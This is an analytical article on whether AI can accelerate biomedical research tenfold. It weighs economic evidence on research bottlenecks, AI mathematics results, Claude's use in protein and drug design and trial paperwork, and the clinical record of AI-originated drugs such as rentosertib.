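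So slow testing doesn't rule out a tenfold speed-up over a decade, provided there are enough laboratories, trial sites and patients for 19 or 46 times as many projects. Learning from the results is the harder problem, because Amodei says researchers need "a few tries" at each problem. A one-year delay leaves time for many tries, but with a five-year delay researchers could see results in people and try again only once in the decade. His forecast therefore depends much more on how long human testing takes than on how clever the AI is.

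### What economists know about research productivity

Amodei's argument assumes that more talent would bring more discoveries. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, which starts from the "country of geniuses", notes that economists' models predict more growth from more researchers, and that the number of researchers has already risen enormously. Growth in rich countries hasn't risen with it. The best-known measurements come from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. It found that the productivity of American research, meaning economic progress per unit of research effort, had been falling by about 5 per cent a year since the 1930s. Doubling the number of components on a computer chip took 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

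If that decline went on for a century, the last step forward would take about 170 times as much effort as the first. AI would face the same rise in difficulty within ten years. It could probably supply enough thinking, since a million copies working at ten times human speed would match ten million people, roughly the number of full-time researchers in the world across all fields. But if harder problems also need many times more experiments, the laboratories would have to grow almost as fast as the AI. Unless the number of human researchers kept growing, the next hundred years without AI would also bring less progress than the last hundred, which would make a century's worth easier for AI to match.

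Drug development looked even worse for a long time. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues showed that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly 80-fold fall. They called this "Eroom's law", reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law. Over part of the same period, chemists became hundreds of times faster at making new compounds, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. The decline despite these gains is probably the best historical evidence against the idea that speeding up laboratory tasks speeds up medicine.

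It isn't decisive, though. Scannell's group blamed several causes, including cautious regulators and the difficulty of improving on good old drugs that had become cheap. In later work with Jim Bosley, Scannell calculated that a small improvement in how well laboratory tests predict a drug's effect in patients could be worth more than testing ten or even a hundred times as many compounds. If AI brings better predictions, as Amodei hopes, it would do something the faster machines of the past did not. The decline also stopped around 2010, partly because geneticists had learned more about which biological targets matter.

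In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) built a model around Amodei's phrase about returns to intelligence. In the model, how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how strictly the tasks depend on one another. He found that a 1 per cent improvement in AI's abilities raises the rate of progress by 1 per cent multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. As AI gets better at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks cost less, so the machines' share of spending shrinks and each further improvement adds less.

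His formula for the rate of progress can also be compared with Amdahl's law. Write γ for the share of tasks AI does, *C* for how many times more cheaply it does them than a person, and θ, a negative number, for how strict the bottlenecks are. Compared with a laboratory where AI has no cost advantage, the speed-up for the same budget is

speed-up = [(1 − γ) + γ*C*^(θ/(1−θ))]^((1−θ)/θ)

When bottlenecks are as strict as possible, with θ going to minus infinity, this becomes Amdahl's law with *C* in place of *k*. Milder bottlenecks are much more favourable to Amodei's forecast. At θ = −1, unlimited AI on half the tasks gives a fourfold speed-up instead of a twofold one, and a tenfold speed-up needs AI to do only about 68 per cent of the tasks, because the laboratory saves money on the tasks AI does and spends it on the rest. Which version suits medicine depends on what the remaining tasks are,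 since more money can buy more technicians and mice but can't make the mice age faster.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the growth economist Charles Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti (2026) studied bottlenecks, which they call "weak links", across the whole American economy. They estimated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, about 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. They used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks were automated and when, a step they call "heroic", so the exact figure shouldn't be given much weight. If the pattern is right, however, faster medical progress depends less on AI becoming even better at thinking about biology than on AI, or the robots it controls, taking over laboratory work and testing.

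In their projections, automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation, but this feedback is slow. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that the large gains will not come until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts his frequent observation that nobody is 100 million times more productive than in the early 1970s, even though a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of that time.

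Others find this too pessimistic. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, against 13 per cent in the fastest of Jones's scenarios, mainly because its author expects automation to come sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and others in which research in one field helps other fields, and growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

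Medicine could speed up tenfold even if the economy as a whole does not, so none of these growth rates is a forecast for curing disease. But medical progress, like economic growth, depends heavily on the tasks that are hardest to automate. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), those tasks are physical. Even with unlimited computing power, the economy still needs human labour if one essential physical task cannot be automated. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI research, where the work only humans can do eventually limits the pace if it shrinks too slowly. *GATE* (2025), a more detailed model of AI automation, includes bottlenecks between human and automated tasks but leaves out rules that stop AI from taking over certain jobs, and medicine has many such rules.

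### Mathematics as a test

If a lack of intelligence holds discovery back, fields that need almost nothing else should speed up first. Mathematics is probably the closest example, and in 2026 it sped up far more than tenfold. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, nearly all in a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and roughly 70 times the old average pace. The previous record for a single year was four. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude at Anthropic, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

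This is strong support for Amodei's view of intelligence, and it came earlier than his definition required, since in June he still put powerful AI a year or two away. It also weakens an obvious objection, that AI can only recombine what people already know or hunt for lucky counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share, 21 per cent, among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October.

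The 70-fold figure should, however, be treated with some caution as a measure of speed, because the problems had been piling up for decades and AI worked through part of the backlog at once. At 32 solutions every six months, the whole list would be gone in little more than another year. Solved problems are also only part of mathematical progress. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, said he knew of no direct practical use so far for any of OpenAI's results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find some. An earlier survey of several fields, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), concluded in August that mathematics had probably sped up but was hard to measure. A count of discoveries can also easily grow faster than their importance. The survey found that reports of software flaws had risen much faster than the number of flaws attackers actually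 used.

Ideas are harder to check in biology than in mathematics. A proof contains everything needed to check it, and a computer can often do the checking. A brilliant theory about what causes Alzheimer's disease may still be wrong, and nobody can tell from reading it. Biology also requires a different kind of know-how. Auffinger (2026), a mathematician who has spent much of the past decade talking to biologists, writes in *Open problems, open mathematics* that their intuition for setting up a new experiment "feels like witchcraft to me". An AI that learns mainly from text may have trouble picking up that skill, although one that directs thousands of experiments could acquire it as biologists do. *AI in Science* expects large returns in the parts of biology that have plenty of data, and a lasting need for human judgement where data are scarce.

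The consequences of failure may matter even more. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and it got results on 372, or 9 per cent. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took 100 to 1,000 dollars' worth of computing. If the failures cost about the same, the whole effort cost at most 4 million dollars, and the 3,600 or so failures harmed nobody. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, which is a similar success rate, but each failure can take years and cost many millions of dollars.

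## How Claude is used in biology and medical research

At Nasdaq, Amodei said Claude was already saving researchers time in protein folding, drug design, cancer genetics and clinical trial administration. The public evidence is fairly good for protein design and paperwork, but thin for cancer genetics. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic or companies that work with Anthropic, although outside laboratories tested some of the results.

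Claude is a language model, so it reads papers, writes and runs code, drafts documents and operates other software. Specialised models such as AlphaFold predict the shapes of proteins, which Claude does not do by itself. Biologists can use these models without Claude, so a good result from using both may be due as much to the specialised model as to Claude.

### Products, partners and the promised results

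Anthropic entered the field in October 2025 with Claude for Life Sciences, a version of Claude that connects to software biologists already used, including PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and Benchling, where laboratories keep their records. Anthropic said scientists had mostly used Claude for single tasks, such as writing statistical code, and it now wanted the model to support the whole process from discovery to sale. *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an app the company added in June 2026. Its coordinating agent can draw on more than 60 skills and connections, and every result comes with a record of how the agent produced it, so that a researcher can check it. pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect* presents the app mainly as a way to reach specialised tools, such as those in Nvidia's BioNeMo collection.

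Anthropic first announced its own drug programmes at the app's launch event, and The Decoder reports that they were meant for diseases other companies consider unprofitable. By September it had a biology laboratory. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that its work had gone beyond computer evaluations.

Anthropic's partners include two large non-profit research organisations, the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Fortune (2026) reports that they use Claude agents to analyse and label data and to coordinate work, tasks that can stretch a project into years. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic, said in September that it would use Claude Science too. *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (Jensen, 2026) describes this as part of a plan to become the world's most AI-driven healthcare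 company.

In August 2026, according to press reports, Amodei promised early results within months. Anthropic published them on 27 October in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026). The six partners were the large drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, four smaller drug companies (BigHat Biosciences, Divergence Labs, Enveda and Generate Biomedicines) and the investment firm The Column Group. 龙 gives a detailed account in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*, on a Chinese financial news site. Amodei kept his promise, but the results are early, as he said they would be, because they concern molecules, mice and documents.

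### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold and similar models predict it from the order of the amino acids, and newer models propose a chain that should fold into a desired shape. Somebody still has to choose which part of a target to aim at, run several models in turn and pick the designs worth making. This usually takes a specialist days or weeks.

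Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an experiment in which two Claude models designed minibinders, small proteins meant to attach tightly to a target protein, as many drugs do. Anthropic supplied a prompt of roughly 20,000 words, scientific papers and access to open-source design models, then left Claude to work for one or two days. Anthropic's staff did little more than approve access requests and keep the computers running. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one successful design.

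That is 27 per cent, compared with the 10 to 15 per cent that Anthropic calls typical. But Anthropic took the typical rate from a public database of designs against many different targets, and Claude had up to 10,000 dollars' worth of computing power per target, far more than most designers can afford. The protein RBX1 allows a closer comparison, because Adaptyv Bio had held an open competition for it. One Claude model had 40 per cent of its RBX1 designs bind, against 3.7 per cent of the competitors' designs, and the model's top-ranked design outperformed the competition's winner.

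Claude also failed in ways that would have been hard to predict. None of its 90 designs for one bacterial protein clearly bound to it. On TNFα, the target of the arthritis drug Humira, the less capable of the two models succeeded where the more capable one failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Researchers therefore still have to make and test the designs, which takes weeks. Anthropic also notes that minibinders are not a standard type of drug and that tight binding is only the first step towards making a drug.

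Claude has since made the specialised models faster. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that an internal model rewrote the code of more than 30 open-source models in just under four weeks, making them about four times as fast on average. If costs fall by the same proportion, a target that took $10,000 of computing would take about $2,500. Anthropic is giving the code away, so other laboratories can benefit without using Claude. This is a modest example of the prediction in Amodei's essay that AI would speed up biology by improving its tools.

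The experts may also have less work to do. For Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026), the company and Citrini Research, an investment research firm, wrote the prompt and four follow-ups. Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience tested 211 of Claude's designs.

### Drug design

Once researchers have a molecule that binds, they keep changing it until it is strong, stable, safe and practical to manufacture. Claude can propose changes, run the specialised models that assess them and analyse the laboratory's measurements. Three of the partners in the October update used it for this kind of work.

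| Company | Aim | Claude's part | Laboratory result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate Biomedicines | Extend CAR-T therapy from blood cancers to solid tumours | Helped six scientists redesign a key stretch of the therapy's genetic instructions | One design was about 70% shorter than the standard version; immune cells made about 10 times as many receptors and killed tumour cells more efficiently |
| Divergence Labs | Treat food allergy by stripping an antibody, IgE, from immune cells | Produced about 35,000 designs in about a month, almost on its own | Three designs bound IgE and 20 stripped it from cells, three of them better than the existing standard drug |
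| BigHat Biosciences | Improve existing drug candidates | Re-analysed the data with researchers halfway through, leading to new measures and experiments | After about 1,010 variants in 10 weeks, the best bound more than 10 times as tightly; another candidate withstood 18°C more heat |

Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, describes the CAR-T result as a tenfold rise in cell activity. According to 龙, the tenfold rise was in the number of receptors, the molecules the cells use to recognise a tumour. More receptors should help, but they don't make a treatment ten times as good.

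These are real projects, so they are more informative than a benchmark, but none of the three results has a comparison group that did the same work without Claude. BigHat, for example, already combined AI with an automated laboratory, so its scientists would have improved their molecules anyway, though it's unclear whether they would have needed 11 weeks or 30.

A time saving can be hard to interpret even with a baseline. In August, Anthropic gave Claude raw files from two instruments that chemists use to check whether they have made the right compound and how pure it is. Claude returned its analyses in 23 and 19 minutes. By hand, this typically takes half an hour to an hour per sample, so Claude saved roughly half the time. But the laboratory that supplied the files had spent only about two minutes of hands-on work on the first kind of file, which is less time than Claude took. The laboratory's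 finished report came four days after the first measurement, and by that comparison Claude was more than 200 times faster, mainly because the sample didn't have to wait in a queue.

Claude's analysis was good. It put the purity at 96.4 per cent, and the laboratory's figure was 96.33. It first reported that four peaks in the data had disappeared in a follow-up test, when only two had, but it caught the mistake itself. This was one routine sample, and a chemist would want to see many more before relying on Claude.

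Claude also helped at Mithril Medicine, a company with one full-time employee that Anthropic bought in July 2026. Its founder, Cody Tranbarger, was developing treatments for two rare muscular dystrophies, inherited diseases in which muscle cells detach from the surrounding tissue. He is trying to reconnect them with an antibody that binds to both. According to 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026), Tranbarger set the direction and judged the results, while Claude organised data, contracts and emails with 11 outside laboratories that did the experiments. He went from an idea to the first mouse results in under 18 months.

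Mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated ones. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the study, compared with one on the highest dose. If that group also had eight mice, a survival gap at least this large in the treatment's favour would occur by chance about one time in seven, so the strength measurements are the better evidence for now. Anthropic expects to be ready for human trials at the end of 2028 at the earliest, two years into the decade Amodei describes in his video.

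### Cancer genetics

Cancer begins when changes in a cell's DNA make the cell multiply out of control. A tumour can contain thousands of changes, most of them harmless, and geneticists try to find the few that drive its growth and might be worth targeting with a drug. They clean the data from sequencing machines, compare the tumour with healthy tissue and read the published research on each suspect gene. A language model can write the code for the first two jobs and do much of the reading. Claude for Life Sciences came with instructions for cleaning single-cell RNA data, which cancer researchers widely use to see which genes are active in each of many thousands of cells.

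Cancer specialists say they value Claude, but the public statements contain few results. Genmab and AstraZeneca, for example, describe what they expect to happen. Tahamtan Ahmadi, chief medical officer of Genmab, which makes antibodies against cancer, says in Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* that the partnership "will empower" Genmab's teams to spend more time on scientific work. AstraZeneca says in Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams* that it hopes for better ways to choose which patients should receive a drug.

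The nearest measured example concerns genetics in general. In January 2026 Anthropic described Biomni, a Stanford University research agent that uses Claude. In an early trial, Biomni took 20 minutes to carry out a genome-wide association study, which searches many people's DNA for variants more common in those with a certain trait. Such a study can take researchers months, mostly because they have to clean the data and interpret the results.

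Finding a link faster doesn't show that it matters. A gene may be unusually active in a tumour because the tumour is growing, in which case blocking it would not help the patient. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs* reports measurable progress in protein and antibody design, but says that work on what causes disease, and on matching patients to drugs, is still early. Doctors want these two things most from cancer genetics. Of Amodei's four examples, this one has the least public evidence.

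### Clinical trial administration

A company that wants to test a drug in people first writes a protocol, a plan that sets out who may take part, what they will receive and how researchers will judge the result. It also needs consent forms, applications to regulators and a final report that can run to hundreds of pages. Much of this text repeats the same facts in prescribed formats, which suits a language model. Anthropic's Korean product page *발견에서 실제 적용까지* gives an example of Claude drafting the protocol for a Phase 2 trial of a Parkinson's drug.

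Novo Nordisk said that the time needed to produce its clinical documentation had fallen from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Maginative's *Anthropic Launches Claude for Life Sciences with Benchling, PubMed Integration* listed this reduction among the main points of the 2025 launch. Novo Nordisk measured it itself, and the ten minutes cover only drafting, after which specialists have to check the text. R&D World notes that Anthropic's own demonstrations require a statistician, a clinical expert, an ethics board and lawyers to approve an AI-written protocol before anyone uses it. It also cites a failure rate of 38.7 per cent on complex tasks, and concludes that Claude is a capable drafting assistant whose work needs review.

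Enveda offers a better test because it compared Claude with people on the same documents. Its manufacturing chemists had been spending up to 75 per cent of their working time on paperwork. In 1,061 pages of manufacturing records, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven they had missed. With Claude's help, the time people spent on the review fell from more than 25 hours to under three. However, Enveda ran the test itself, and the results do not include a number for false alarms.

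Bristol Myers Squibb uses Claude before trials begin to compare plans and estimate how likely a study is to succeed. Michael Pourdehnad, who leads early clinical development in blood cancers and cell therapy there, said that a single prompt produced a complete first analysis that would usually take people several days. Nobody can check the estimates until the trials finish. Bristol Myers Squibb and Anthropic plan to examine in 2027 whether Claude can raise the success rate of early development.

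All these examples concern the work around a trial. When Claude for Life Sciences launched, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences research and development, said AI could not shorten the trials themselves, according to Dataconomy. He expected the gains to come from data analysis and paperwork. Thirteen months later, Amodei told the Nasdaq audience that AI could also speed up trials substantially. The customers' results so far fit Kauderer-Abrams's view better.

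### Three months saved in a twelve-year programme

Claude also drafted two regulatory documents for Enveda. One took four hours, while people usually need about three months. That time covers only drafting, and the source gives no information on how much correction the document needed or whether a regulator accepted it.

Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis, puts the development of a drug at twelve years, The Decoder reports. Taking three months off leaves eleven years and nine months, so

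speed-up = 12 / 11.75 ≈ 1.02

With Claude, staff finish the document more than a hundred times faster, even counting only working hours, but the whole programme goes just 2 per cent faster, and only if everything else was waiting for the document. If staff would have written it while an animal study was running, Claude saves them a lot of work but the drug arrives no sooner. To double the speed of the programme, the company would have to eliminate 24 such delays, one after another.

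Savings across a whole stage are larger. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports that a survey of 80 drug industry leaders and insiders by the investment bank TD Cowen found AI was cutting the time and cost of preclinical work by as much as 70 per cent. That figure covers all AI tools and is a maximum, with most savings smaller. If preclinical work takes five of the twelve years, a 70 per cent cut would save three and a half years and make the whole programme 1.4 times as fast. Narasimhan thinks new AI models could cut the twelve years to seven or eight, a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.7 times.

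Companies could also use the time they save to run more projects. Narasimhan thinks better safety predictions could double the share of drugs that succeed, from 8 to 16 per cent, which would double the number of new medicines without making any of them arrive sooner. The savings that Claude's users have reported do not measure either effect. At the Column Group's new company, Pleiades, a small team is meant to run more and harder drug programmes than usual. So far Pleiades has built one tool with Claude, for judging whether a drug target is worth pursuing, and has used it on 45 pairs of targets and diseases.

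## Laboratory and clinical tests of AI-originated treatments

By December 2026, AI systems had proposed treatments that worked in cells and in mice, and one drug that came largely from AI had done well in a small trial in patients. But no drug for which AI both picked the target and designed the molecule had finished a Phase 3 trial, the large test whose results usually determine whether regulators approve a drug. People also use "AI-originated" much more loosely, for example for a new use of an old drug or a better molecule against a target biologists already knew, and some of those treatments have got further.

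### Hypotheses tested in cells

In May 2026 *Nature* published papers on two systems that propose biomedical hypotheses. In both, several AI agents search the literature, suggest ideas and criticise each other's suggestions. Juraj Gottweis and colleagues at Google described the first in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. A scientist gives Co-Scientist a goal, and its agents compare rival hypotheses in a tournament and refine those that do well. Hypotheses scored higher on the system's automated scoring when it had more computing time, but the laboratory tests were more informative.

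One test was on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Google's researchers showed experts the AI's 30 highest-ranked proposals for reusing existing drugs. The experts picked five, and three of those killed leukaemia cells in a dish. That is a good result, but many compounds kill cancer cells this way. It's also hard to say how much the AI added, because the experts had rejected 25 of its proposals and nobody tested five drugs they had chosen without it. The researchers say the drugs still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment, Nature Asia reports.

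The Stanford geneticist Gary Peltz compared drugs chosen by AI with his own choices for treating liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. According to Google DeepMind (2026), he asked Co-Scientist for three candidates and chose two himself because they featured prominently in the research literature. He tested all five on live human liver cells. Two of the AI's three drugs reduced the scarring, and neither of his helped. With so few drugs, luck could easily explain the difference. If exactly two of the five drugs worked and the AI had no special skill, both would be among its three picks 30 per cent of the time.

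In a third test, Co-Scientist had to explain how certain pieces of DNA spread antibiotic resistance between species of bacteria. Within two days it reached an explanation that José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had spent years working out and had not yet published. The test was useful because the answer was already known, but the result added nothing to what Penadés knew. His group had published a closely related finding in 2023, which gave the system a strong hint.

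The second system, Robin, comes from FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. According to Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026), it goes a step further than Co-Scientist by analysing experimental results and using them to choose the next experiments. FutureHouse used Robin to look for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells behind the retina takes in the debris that light-sensing cells shed. Robin proposed making those cells take in more, and suggested drugs that might do it. People ran the experiments and gave Robin the data. Robin then proposed a follow-up experiment to see which genes a promising drug switched on, and the results pointed to ABCA1, a gene that helps cells get rid of cholesterol.

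The best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* credits Robin with every hypothesis, analysis and figure in the paper's main text, and Clinical Laboratory International (2026) adds that human analysts confirmed Robin's interpretation of the data. The original project took about two and a half months from idea to paper. FutureHouse (2025) later reported that the approach had also worked in cells taken from human eyes, and that Robin had proposed a second compound, KL001, which nobody had ever given to a person. The repeat in human cells is reassuring, but it came from the same organisation as the original work.

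FutureHouse said that, to its knowledge, nobody had suggested drugs of ripasudil's type for dry macular degeneration before, and that its researchers would have struggled to reach the idea without AI. Critics on Twitter replied that it was obvious in retrospect. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, FutureHouse accepts that the finding is not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to the 2016 move by Google's AlphaGo that astonished professional Go players. Ars Technica calls the hypotheses from both systems largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that". Neither system has produced a new method like CRISPR, which is the kind of discovery Amodei's argument mostly relies on.

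### New molecules and robot laboratories

Antibiotics suit AI design unusually well because bacteria in a dish are the same organisms that make people ill, whereas liver cells in a dish only roughly approximate a liver. In August 2025, James Collins's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in *Cell* that its models had generated more than 36 million possible compounds. The group made and tested only 24, in large part because chemists still had to work out which designs they could make. Seven killed bacteria selectively. In mice, one of the two best cleared much of a drug-resistant gonorrhoea infection, and the other cleared much of a drug-resistant MRSA skin infection. The two appeared to work in different ways.

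Antibody design has also moved quickly. In June 2025, the American start-up Chai Discovery reported that its model Chai-2 had designed antibodies from scratch for 52 targets. For half of the targets, it found at least one antibody that bound within 20 attempts. Earlier methods often needed thousands. The Chai-2 figures are the company's own, and as with Claude's minibinders, binding is an early step towards a treatment.

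Some laboratories have also automated their experiments. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory that makes proteins outside living cells. The model chose the mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to choose the next round. After testing more than 36,000 mixtures, the system had cut the cost of making a standard test protein by about 40 per cent. Staff still loaded supplies and kept the equipment running. The system is close to the "virtual biologist" of Amodei's essay, but its task was among the most favourable in biology, since each reaction takes hours and a machine can measure the result directly.

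### Rentosertib

The best test in patients so far is of rentosertib, a daily treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease scars the lungs for no known reason, and without treatment people typically live three to five years after diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but don't stop it.

Insilico Medicine started looking for a drug target in 2019. Its PandaOmics software combined several kinds of molecular data from scarred tissue with a score for how closely each gene is linked to ageing, and ranked the protein TNIK near the top. A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules that might block TNIK. Insilico's chemists made and tested fewer than 80 of them and had a candidate after about 18 months. The first volunteer received a tiny dose in November 2021, and a full Phase 1 trial began in early 2022, under 30 months after the search began, compared with a more usual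 five or six years.

Cancer researchers already knew about TNIK and had published a molecule in 2016 that blocks it. The AI identified TNIK as a target for lung fibrosis and helped design a new molecule, while people made the compounds, ran the animal studies and decided what to develop further.

The Phase 2a trial of rentosertib randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Its main purpose was to check safety. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) reports that side effects were about as common in every group, although some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres on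 placebo. The increase is striking because a treatment for this disease is normally considered successful if it slows the decline.

But those two groups had only 18 and 17 patients, and the gap between them comes from the best of three doses. Judging by the paper's margins of error, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in 15 if the drug did nothing. Insilico's first announcement, in November 2024, put the placebo group's loss at 62.3 millilitres, three times the figure it later published, which suggests how much the result depends on the analysis.

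Bexotegrast, from the American company Pliant Therapeutics, is a discouraging precedent. It looked at least as good at the same stage. Patients on its highest dose gained about 30 millilitres over 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost about 110. Pliant stopped the larger trial in early 2025 after more patients on the drug than on placebo had problems related to their lung disease.

Rentosertib is now undergoing the same kind of test. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient in its Phase 3 trial had received a dose. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat them for 52 weeks. The main measure is the yearly decline in lung capacity. McTiernan notes that the design follows that of the trial for nerandomilast, which the FDA approved for this disease in October 2025. But that trial had 1,177 patients, and the higher dose preserved about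 69 millilitres of lung capacity over the year. If Insilico splits its patients evenly between drug and placebo, its trial would have only about a 60 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Insilico is therefore counting on rentosertib to work considerably better than nerandomilast, which fits Amodei's argument that very good drugs can have small trials.

For a forecast about speed, the dates matter as much as the result. AI probably saved around three years in the laboratory. Human testing has already taken five years, and even if every patient had enrolled on the first day, the trial could not end before September 2027. Nearly two years passed between the first Phase 2a results and the first Phase 3 dose, longer than Insilico took to get from a target to a candidate drug. If approval came in 2029, the whole project would have taken ten years instead of perhaps 13, making it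 about 1.3 times as fast.

### Other drugs, and whether regulators have approved any

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it with software from Schrödinger, whose programs use physics and machine learning to predict how tightly a molecule will bind, and the Japanese drug company Takeda bought it for 4 billion dollars up front. In a Phase 3 trial against a rival pill, deucravacitinib, 36.5 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9 per cent on the rival. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, Stein Gold (2026), who led the trial, attributes the difference to how selectively the drug blocks its target, TYK2, and how long the effect lasts. Chemists hope to improve selectivity with such software, but TYK2 was already the target of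 deucravacitinib, which had been on sale since 2022.

The FDA is due to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), which covers it as an ordinary Takeda product and does not mention AI. In 2025, Generate Biomedicines, one of Anthropic's partners, announced two Phase 3 trials of an asthma antibody, with about 1,600 patients in total. The antibody also has a familiar target, and the company used AI to engineer it to need only two injections a year.

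Other AI-originated treatments reached human trials but then failed. Exscientia, a British company, and its Japanese partner Sumitomo began human tests of DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, in 2020. Exscientia said AI had helped design it in under a year, instead of the usual four or five. Sumitomo dropped it after Phase 1. In 2023 an eczema ointment from BenevolentAI, another British company, proved safe in a trial with 91 patients but relieved itching and inflammation no better than a placebo. In 2025 the American company Recursion dropped REC-994, which it had picked for a rare disease of the brain's blood vessels by using AI to compare images of cells. Brain scans had looked promising after a year, but longer treatment didn't confirm the benefit.

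BenevolentAI also probably had the clearest clinical success. In February 2020 its researchers used an AI-built map of medical knowledge to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis pill. In a trial with about 1,500 hospital patients, 8 per cent of those who took it died within 28 days, compared with 13 per cent on placebo. The FDA authorised emergency use in November 2020, nine months after the suggestion, and gave full approval in 2022. The pandemic and a decade of earlier work on baricitinib made that speed possible.

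Whether regulators had approved an AI-originated treatment by December 2026 depends on what counts as AI-originated. They had if the term includes a new use for an old drug. They also had if it includes any drug in which Schrödinger's software played an important role, because the company credits the software with contributing to two leukaemia drugs that the FDA approved in 2017 and 2018. Under the strict definition, in which AI finds the target and generates the molecule, they had approved none. McTiernan describes rentosertib as the first such drug to reach the stage of testing on which approval normally depends, and the first patient at that stage started treatment only in September.

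### Success rates

The best-known attempt to measure whether using AI makes drugs less likely to fail is a 2024 paper by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group. They counted 75 molecules from AI-focused companies that had entered human trials since 2015, and calculated the success rate in each phase for those that had finished it by the end of 2023. The table compares their results with an industry association's figures for all drugs between 2011 and 2020. The last column gives the range of true success rates consistent with such small samples.

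| Phase | All drugs | AI-discovered drugs | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52% | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68–97% |
| Phase 2 | 29% | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12–74% |

The difference in Phase 1 success rates looks real. Raising the Phase 1 rate to 88 per cent, with everything else unchanged, would lift a drug's overall chance of approval from about 8 per cent to about 13. But Phase 1 mostly tests whether people can tolerate a drug. Phase 2 is usually the first serious test of whether the biological idea behind it is right, and ten drugs are far too few to show whether AI-discovered drugs have a different success rate there from other drugs.

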